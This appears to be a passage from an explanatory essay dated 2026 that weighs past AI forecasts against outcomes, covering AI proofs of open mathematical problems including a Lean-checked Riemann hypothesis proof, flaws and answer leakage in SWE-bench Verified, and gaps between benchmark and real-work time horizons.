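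Lifland and Kokotajlo had a motive to be generous in grading their own forecasts, but they didn't choose the most flattering method. They averaged by category, which gave a lower figure than the 75% they would have got by averaging all the individual predictions.

In July 2026 they added a note raising the estimate to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70 to 90%. Some of that rise comes from the update leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow result on SWE-bench Verified. The update also reports some clear misses. For example, in the scenario China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign that it had.

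AI progress ran at 75% of the pace one scenario predicted, but most other forecasts were too slow by a larger margin. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen months. That range is wide, and he chose it after seeing the results.

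Todd expected rapid progress, but most of his numerical forecasts were still too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made ten forecasts in January 2026 about tasks AI might do that year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports the results as of August. AI had earned perfect marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, both of which Cotra had thought likely. It was far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Cotra judged that, overall, AI was reaching the milestones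 30 to 50% faster than expected, but noted that the forecasts had to use tasks that are easy to specify, which are also easier for AI.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists in 2021, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed. Hinton's prediction was more accurate about reading images than about jobs. In 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google reported that a program had outperformed six radiologists at reading mammograms. But radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors, so a program that reads one kind of scan replaces only part of their work.

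Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have fully autonomous cars by 2020. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) lists this among his misses. In October 2020 a different company, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. So a car could drive itself by Musk's date, on roads that its makers had mapped in detail. Expanding the service to a handful of other cities took about five more years, and building a car that can drive itself anywhere is harder still.

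The heads of AI companies have also expected progress too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research concluded that this had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. The share of code it writes is a poor guide to how useful AI is. In 2025, when AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, employees reported that it made them only 20 to 40% faster.

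Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. It is too early to know whether that forecast is right. Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance.

The website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by August 2026 and marked four of them as missed. However, it picks the "loudest" public predictions, and extreme predictions attract attention. Some of the entries are also hard to grade. For example, one of the four misses is a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, but he had written only that they "may".

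In a 2025 trial by METR, sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut the time by about 20%.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in a follow-up, METR instead found programmers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and that METR thinks these figures are too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, employees estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. The first trial gives reason to be wary of such estimates, and the update also suggests that they are too high.

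Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected too little progress on AI benchmarks and too much growth in computing power, in publications and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. But forecasters don't always overestimate AI outside of tests, since nearly everyone guessed too low on the revenue of AI companies.

### How few independent results there are

The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament look like four separate tests of the forecasters. If they were, one could multiply the probabilities. The superforecasters' answers would then imply a chance of

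0.023 × 0.072 × 0.093 × 0.201 ≈ 0.00003

that all four things would happen, or about 1 in 32,000. The experts' answers would imply about 1 in 500, which is 65 times as high and would make them much the better forecasters.

But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If any progress fast enough to win a gold medal in mathematics would also have produced the other three scores, the chance of all four is just the chance of the gold medal, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The experts' figure is then less than four times the superforecasters'. The truth lies between this case and one in which the four results are independent, probably nearer this one.

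The record as a whole also calls for caution, because many of the forecasts are not independent. Simon, Minsky and Good wrote at about the same time and had similar hopes, so their errors are closer to one mistake than to three. Nearly all the scored forecasts since 2022 cover the same few years, when language models improved unusually fast. Someone who always expected rapid progress would have seemed wrong in 1980 and right in 2026 without having learned anything in between. Todd's ranking, in which company leaders were nearly right, would have been very different for driverless cars in 2020.

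### Which methods did best

Extending the current trend has the best record of any forecasting method. It beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and on Cybench it would have helped those who argued from difficulty. It fails when the growth rate changes, as happened with time horizons in 2026 and company revenue in 2025. A forecaster can also get the trend right but start from an outdated figure, so it helps to check how old the latest figure is.

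Taking the median of many people's forecasts also improved accuracy in the tournament by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one who beats five-sixths of the others. A median can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, which is why the medians for AI were still too low.

People's views about AGI seem to make little difference to how accurately they forecast the next year or two. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 gave higher forecasts for test scores than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy in the tournament and people's estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. Good forecasters of next year's scores disagree about the long run as much as everyone else, so we can't yet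 use their record to judge whose date for AGI to believe.

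## The prediction that AI would not solve open problems in mathematics

Most of the forecasts in the last section concerned tests whose answers somebody already knew. Many people expected unsolved mathematics to be much harder for AI. In the December 2024 survey, which according to Todd covered more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving problems like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. The list has seven problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each. By the end of November 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, including the best known on that list, the Riemann hypothesis.

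### The forecasts and the reasons for them

LEAP's experts were more hopeful in 2025. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040, which is easier than solving one alone. Their forecasts varied widely, from 30% or less in the lowest quarter to at least 81% in the highest. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

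One reason for doubt was that AI did badly even on problems that people had already solved. FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI launched in November 2024, consists of several hundred unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. The best score at the time was 2%. Two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, commented on the hardest problems in the set. Timothy Gowers said that getting even one right was well beyond AI, and Terence Tao expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". In 2025 only 23% of LEAP's experts, and 6% of the public, expected AI to have more or less mastered FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

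Todd also suspected that mastering FrontierMath would not be enough, because there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. This worry was sensible, since whoever writes a FrontierMath problem knows that an expert can solve it with existing methods, and nobody can be sure of that for a problem that everyone has so far failed to solve.

A journalist for Quanta Magazine expected AI to have little effect on mathematics, partly because language models make things up, and has since admitted to having a poor intuition for exponential growth. Few people predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

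### What AI solved in 2026

OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% within weeks of the benchmark's launch. Epoch AI records that the best score was 41% by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one centimetre apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, and never as fast as *n* raised to a fixed power greater than 1. The model constructed arrangements with n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number of about 10⁻³⁸, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. Any fixed ε above zero is enough to refute the conjecture, although with one this small the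 extra factor n^ε doesn't reach 2 until *n* has more than 10³⁷ digits. A human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 50,849,235 primes below a billion. The true number is 50,847,534, so the formula is off by 1,701. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any large number *x* is never more than about √x times the logarithm of *x*. Computers can confirm this up to any chosen limit, but only a proof covers every *x*. Mathematicians state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function,

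ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which they extend to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself has no value. The hypothesis is that whenever ζ(s) = 0, the real part of *s* is exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

In the summer of 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, reports that Claude failed, but did prove that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Anthropic added that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 12 August *Scientific American* published Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*.

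On 20 November, 100 days after that article, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it builds on a method Sergei Stepanov devised for a related and easier statement. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to make the method work for ordinary whole numbers. Anthropic's remark in August may still have been correct, because it concerned particular techniques, much as Rutherford's figures concerned beams of protons, but readers who took it to mean that a proof was far off were mistaken.

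Between those two dates, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The mathematician Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction", according to *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

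Another was the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The problem it concerns can be pictured as a party where every guest wears one of many colours. For certain pairs of guests, a rule matches each colour one might wear with exactly one colour for the other, so that if Ann wears red, Bob must wear blue, and if she wears green, he must wear yellow. If all the rules can be satisfied at once, it is easy to find out how by choosing a colour for Ann, following the rules from guest to guest, and starting again with another colour if the rules conflict. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard once a few rules have to be broken, and that with enough colours it is NP-hard even to tell a party where 99% of the rules can hold from one where at most 1% can. The conjecture implies that, for many practical problems, the best approximate methods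 known are the best possible, unless P = NP.

In September, OpenAI had also announced a solution to a second Millennium problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions a dispute over who deserves credit for the solution.

| 2026 | Result | Proof checked by computer? |
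|---|---|---|
| August | At least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis | Yes |
| September | Navier–Stokes | Not by late October |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture | Yes |
| October | All 372 problems in OpenAI's release | 42% of them |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Yes |

The 42% matters because OpenAI warned that some of the unchecked results "could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for research mathematics.

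### Checking a proof that nobody understands

Alpöge published only 17 million lines of code, with no paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step of a proof only if it follows from fixed logical rules. Nobody has to trust Claude or Alpöge, but the code might still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis, or the kernel might have a bug.

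Volunteers ruled out both within about a day. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The two statements matched. Several kernels written by different people then accepted the proof. The fastest took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

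People will take much longer to understand the proof. Maier wrote three days after the release that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has produced a provisional 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as open on 25 November, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance by mathematicians.

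The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think results like these are worth little on their own. Their paper *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed its proof, and that hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use up the attention this requires. They may be right about what mathematics is for, but the researchers in 2024 were forecasting when AI would *solve* a famous problem, and a proof can do that even if nobody enjoys reading it. DeMillo and Lipton also worry about specification, or whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. The comparison with Mathlib settles that worry for the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet made such a comparison for the October results.

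### Why the reasons for doubt failed

AI began solving open problems in mathematics before it had mastered FrontierMath, a test whose problems have known answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement of a follow-up test made up entirely of unsolved problems, AI had already solved several of Erdős's open problems by the end of 2025. The best FrontierMath score at that point was about 41%. If there had been a large gap between known answers and new insights, AI should have mastered FrontierMath first and then made no headway on open problems for years.

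Perhaps people had overrated the difference between open problems and benchmark problems with known answers. A model isn't given the answer to a FrontierMath question, just as it isn't given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Open problems are usually harder, because many experts have already failed to solve them, but those experts may all have failed for the same reason, such as not knowing a method from a distant field. A model might know that method, because it has been trained on most published mathematics, while a mathematician knows only a few methods well. The unit distance problem is about points on a plane, and the model refuted Erdős's conjecture with advanced results from number theory. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his own favourite tricks, from ergodic theory, had turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

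Some of the proofs also contain ideas that seem new. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, read OpenAI's proof on the night of its release. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her reaction in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper horribly written, and described the mathematical code at its centre as completely new and "some alien craziness". The model also solved a problem about quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

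The models were unreliable, but this mattered less than people thought. If only one in a hundred of a model's attempts at a proof is correct, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a proof checker will find it. Errors then add to the cost instead of making the work useless, and the cost was modest. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each of OpenAI's results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

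The problems AI solved were to some extent the easy ones, since OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 and failed on nine out of ten. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) started from the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, a list that did not depend on what AI could do. People and AI had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in any year was four.

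Some also suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which may need more searching than thought. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. They made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's release.

Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes a stronger reply. He argues that nobody can say AI's supporters chose the Riemann hypothesis afterwards, because for decades people had named it as the result that would show AI had become dangerously capable. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

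### How bad the forecasts were

The researchers' median of 2054 still left some chance of a solution by 2026. A 50% chance over 30 years, with the same chance each year, comes to 2.3% a year, or between 4 and 5% by November 2026. The same calculation for LEAP's median expert gives about 7%. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to an event that then happens has made a poor forecast, but not a terrible one. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so the proof clearly meets LEAP's standard of substantial help, but someone who requires AI to work alone could object that he contributed. They would then have to judge the prediction by results such as the unit distance problem, which is famous but carries no Millennium Prize.

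The forecasts look worse given how many other problems AI solved. Someone who gave AI a 5% chance of solving one famous problem would presumably have given it a far lower chance of solving 32 of the top 100. But most of those results depend on the same improvement in a few companies' models, so the forecasters made one large mistake rather than 32 separate ones.

### Where checking is expensive

Proofs are unusually easy to check. One of the unsolved problems in Epoch AI's follow-up test is to find a square grid, 668 cells on each side, filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had failed for decades to find such a grid, but a computer can check one in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

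Most work can't be checked this reliably. Suppose an AI writes plans for merging two hospitals, and again only one plan in a hundred is good. The managers who review the plans approve every good one, but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, they approve the 100 good ones and 495 bad ones, so about five out of six approved plans are bad. The managers may not find out whether they chose a good one until years after the merger, when it is too late to try another. Generating more plans doesn't help, because the proportion of approved plans that are bad stays the same. To lower it, either the AI has to write better plans or the managers have to get better at judging them.

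The mathematical results are strong evidence of how well AI can do tasks that have a quick and reliable test, and weaker evidence for other tasks. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expressed a similar view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason.

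Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation a week after the Riemann proof. The results in mathematics don't directly answer Erdil's point about slow and expensive experiments, since a serious test of a new training method may take weeks, whereas a computer could check the Riemann proof in a few minutes. Patel's forecast for every field by 2030 has the further difficulty that it includes work like the hospital merger.

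Even mathematicians do some work that no proof-checking kernel can verify, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. Aaronson wrote that everyone who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems" was now in the same position as Moshkovitz. All the problems described here were crisply stated before AI attempted them. Riemann, Erdős and Khot had to judge that they were worth posing, and it took other people years to find out that they had chosen well.

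## Whether success on tests and hard problems brings general intelligence closer

Few people in this debate still deny that AI does well on tests or has solved hard problems in mathematics. The two sides disagree about what those successes imply for ordinary work, where nobody writes the questions in advance and a bad decision may take months to show. Sceptics point to faults in the tests and to much weaker results inside the AI companies. Their critics reply that AI has also improved quickly on real projects and in unfamiliar settings.

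### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies soon made it a standard test of programming. It has 500 problems, each based on a reported fault or request in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the original human fix.

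In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests were too narrow. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the fault correctly but used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the human fix dealt with three, and the tests checked all three.

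Faults like these make scores too low. The flawed problems come to 82, or about 16% of the full 500, so a perfect programmer who failed all of them would score 84%. (OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so it would be wrong to say that 59% of the whole test is faulty.)

Leaked answers make scores too high. Because the 12 projects are public, their code and past fixes end up in training data. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or fixes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix exactly when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (6% of the test) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the grading tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized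 the setting from the project's history.

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified could therefore be too low or too high, and a model that beats another by three points may simply have memorized more of the test. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" in its catalogue of benchmarks.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith, who think AGI is impossible, use the audit to argue that benchmarks are poor evidence of general ability. The leaked answers support this argument, but the faulty tests made the models look worse than they were. The two also cite SWE-bench Pro, which includes private commercial code. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of this gap arises because SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and harder.

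### Tuning to the test

Even a test with no leaks or faults can mislead once companies compete on it. Landgrebe and Smith appeal to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. For example, a school judged on spelling tests may teach the spelling list and neglect writing.

One of their examples is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Researchers found that some companies had privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical versions, and luck typically moves a score up or down by 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 15 points above the model's true level.

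Leaked test questions are also hard to rule out. When researchers hid a wrong answer option in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess it, which is difficult to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect such leaks. But suspecting a leak doesn't show how large it is, and a score of 90% with some leaked answers may still reflect a great deal of ability. To find out how much ability a model has, researchers need to look at work it has done outside tests.

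### Time horizons in real work

The time horizon is a natural measure for this because it is expressed in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take people about 110 minutes with 50% success, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it has doubled every three or four months since 2024.

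The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam's other figures imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

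The benchmark half of the comparison is an estimate, not a METR measurement. It converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a time horizon. The exact ratios therefore depend on how accurate that conversion is.

OpenAI's own figures support the other half. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers how often coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table. The last two rows come from the kind of curve METR uses, in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length.

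| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. This is only a rough check, because each curve rests on two points and the 80% horizons lie far below the task lengths in the data. The table also shows that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the success rate one chooses. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's long-run trend, but at 80% it hardly changed. Naam, who uses 80%, concludes that real progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest. Someone who used 50% could reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data.

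OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which jobs suit the agents.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, likewise concluded that AI was not significantly speeding up AI research from end to end, although it was automating some parts of the work with people still involved.

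### Why real tasks are harder

METR's original tasks came with full instructions and an automatic check. A researcher who tells an agent to "fix the slow data loader" may not say which loader, how fast it needs to be, or that a colleague is rewriting half of it this week. A human assistant would know some of this already and ask about the rest.

Some of the tasks may also be impossible, perhaps because the fault is in a machine the agent can't reach or because the idea it is testing doesn't work. Naam considers this objection, but judging by OpenAI's figures, it probably can't explain the whole gap. Agents completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. If that were 80% of the possible tasks, only 44% of all the tasks would have been possible. More than half of what OpenAI's researchers asked for would then have been impossible for anyone, which is hard to believe given that they do this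 work for a living.

Human help makes a large difference. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That announcement is compatible with the 35% success rate only because the intern works under human direction. It is a useful assistant, but someone still has to notice when it has gone wrong.

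Performance also varies widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average over all tasks or a single time horizon does not show this variation.

METR has reached a similar view of its own measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated it in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They say in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR, whose staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments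 less well than people did.

Newsroom America also reports that newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reach "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the staff finding nothing useful, unless a test could clear the bar without being useful. Either way, the models improved at a task that has no automatic check.

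Anthropic's models might do much better in real research than those of OpenAI and Google, but outsiders can't tell. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence and was able to publish its main conclusions. One of them, as Williams summarises it, is that Anthropic's models have been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI itself. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

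### Capability, reliability and adoption

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people confuse what AI can do with how dependably it does it and how widely organisations use it. A high score on the bar exam, for example, is poor evidence that a system can practise law, because a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is important and improving, but expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity did.

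A system can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. An AI assistant that booked business trips correctly 80% of the time would clearly have the capability, but the chance that five bookings in a row were all correct would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. Somebody would have to check every ticket, which would use up much of the time the assistant saved, whereas nobody would bother to check if it were right 99.9% of the time.

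Adoption takes longer still. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and law firms to need similar reorganisation before they benefit much from AI, however good the models are.

This is a good argument against expecting sudden economic change, but most of it does not concern whether AGI is near, because under the definitions in the first section a system can be AGI before many people use it. Reliability does matter to that question, since a system that needs constant checking would not meet LEAP's definition of AGI or pass Legg's test.

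Kapoor and Narayanan have not moved towards saying that AGI is impossible. Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that METR's more creative tests were a welcome change, and he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Williams, who recently interviewed Narayanan, counts him among the "responsible sceptics", who accept that AI is advancing rapidly and have doubts only about how fast and how far its effects will go.

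### Work without an answer key

If high scores came mostly from leaked answers, AI should do badly on work that has no answer to leak. One could still suspect leaks in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as animations, architectural designs and small video games. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. It succeeds only if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

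The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large rise for one year. A model can't reach these scores by memorising, because there are many ways to make a good animation and the judges aren't looking for a particular one.

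Companies may well have trained their models on projects similar to those in the test. But when a test is a broad sample of real work, training for it is much the same as learning the work. Pupils who wrote hundreds of essays to prepare for a writing test would become good writers.

The index still covers only part of what people do. Its projects begin with a written brief and end with a set of files, so it leaves out managing a team and keeping a client happy for ten years. The best agent also fails on more than half of the projects.

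FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, addresses a weakness of SWE-bench Verified. It grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainers would accept it, which depends on whether the change works, whether others can read it, and whether it fits the rest of the code. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to Anthropic. That is impressive, but maintainers would still reject about half of its changes, so people still need to review its work.

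AI has also made progress with physical work, which many sceptics expected to come last. In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines and succeeded 96% of the time. That is still one failure in 25, in a setting far more orderly than a kitchen. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

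Success on unfamiliar problems is also hard to attribute to memory. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without stated rules, and no one had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argued that the mathematical results of summer 2026 were less novel than they appeared. That may be true of some of them, but the criticism is much harder to apply to the proofs that followed in October and November, because experts who had spent years on the same problems found ideas in those proofs that were new to them.

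The two kinds of evidence are compatible. AI has improved quickly on work it could not have memorised, but it is still much less dependable in everyday work than its benchmark scores suggest.

### Infeasible, or poorly measured?

Showing that SWE-bench Verified is faulty removes a reason for thinking that AGI is near, but gives no reason for thinking that it is far off or impossible. For that conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith need their argument from mathematics, which the audit does not strengthen.

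Naam's gap is more informative because it was measured on real work, but what it implies depends on how it changes over time. If horizons in real work stay 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, real work is about five doublings behind, since 33 is about 2⁵. That is a delay of 20 months if horizons double every four months, or about three years if they double every seven. Either delay would matter a great deal to a government making plans, but both are short compared with the disagreements over when AGI will arrive.

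If real work is improving more slowly than benchmarks, as Naam believes, the delay keeps growing. If the trends in the OpenAI figures continued, agents would be able to do a 40-hour task with 50% success in a little under two years, but with 80% success only in about eleven years. These estimates only illustrate how much the choice of success rate matters, because two curves with two points each are too little data for an eleven-year forecast. Even on the slower curve, though, agents would eventually manage longer tasks.

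Williams draws a similar conclusion about scepticism in general. Many people in AI expect machines to take over most AI research within a few years, become far more capable than any human soon afterwards, and then transform the world very quickly. Williams sympathises with those who doubt this, partly because such drastic changes are rare, but argues that the best objections show at most that these people are wrong about speed and scale, not about where AI is heading. Since none of the objections is conclusive, Williams thinks governments should take the faster scenarios seriously.

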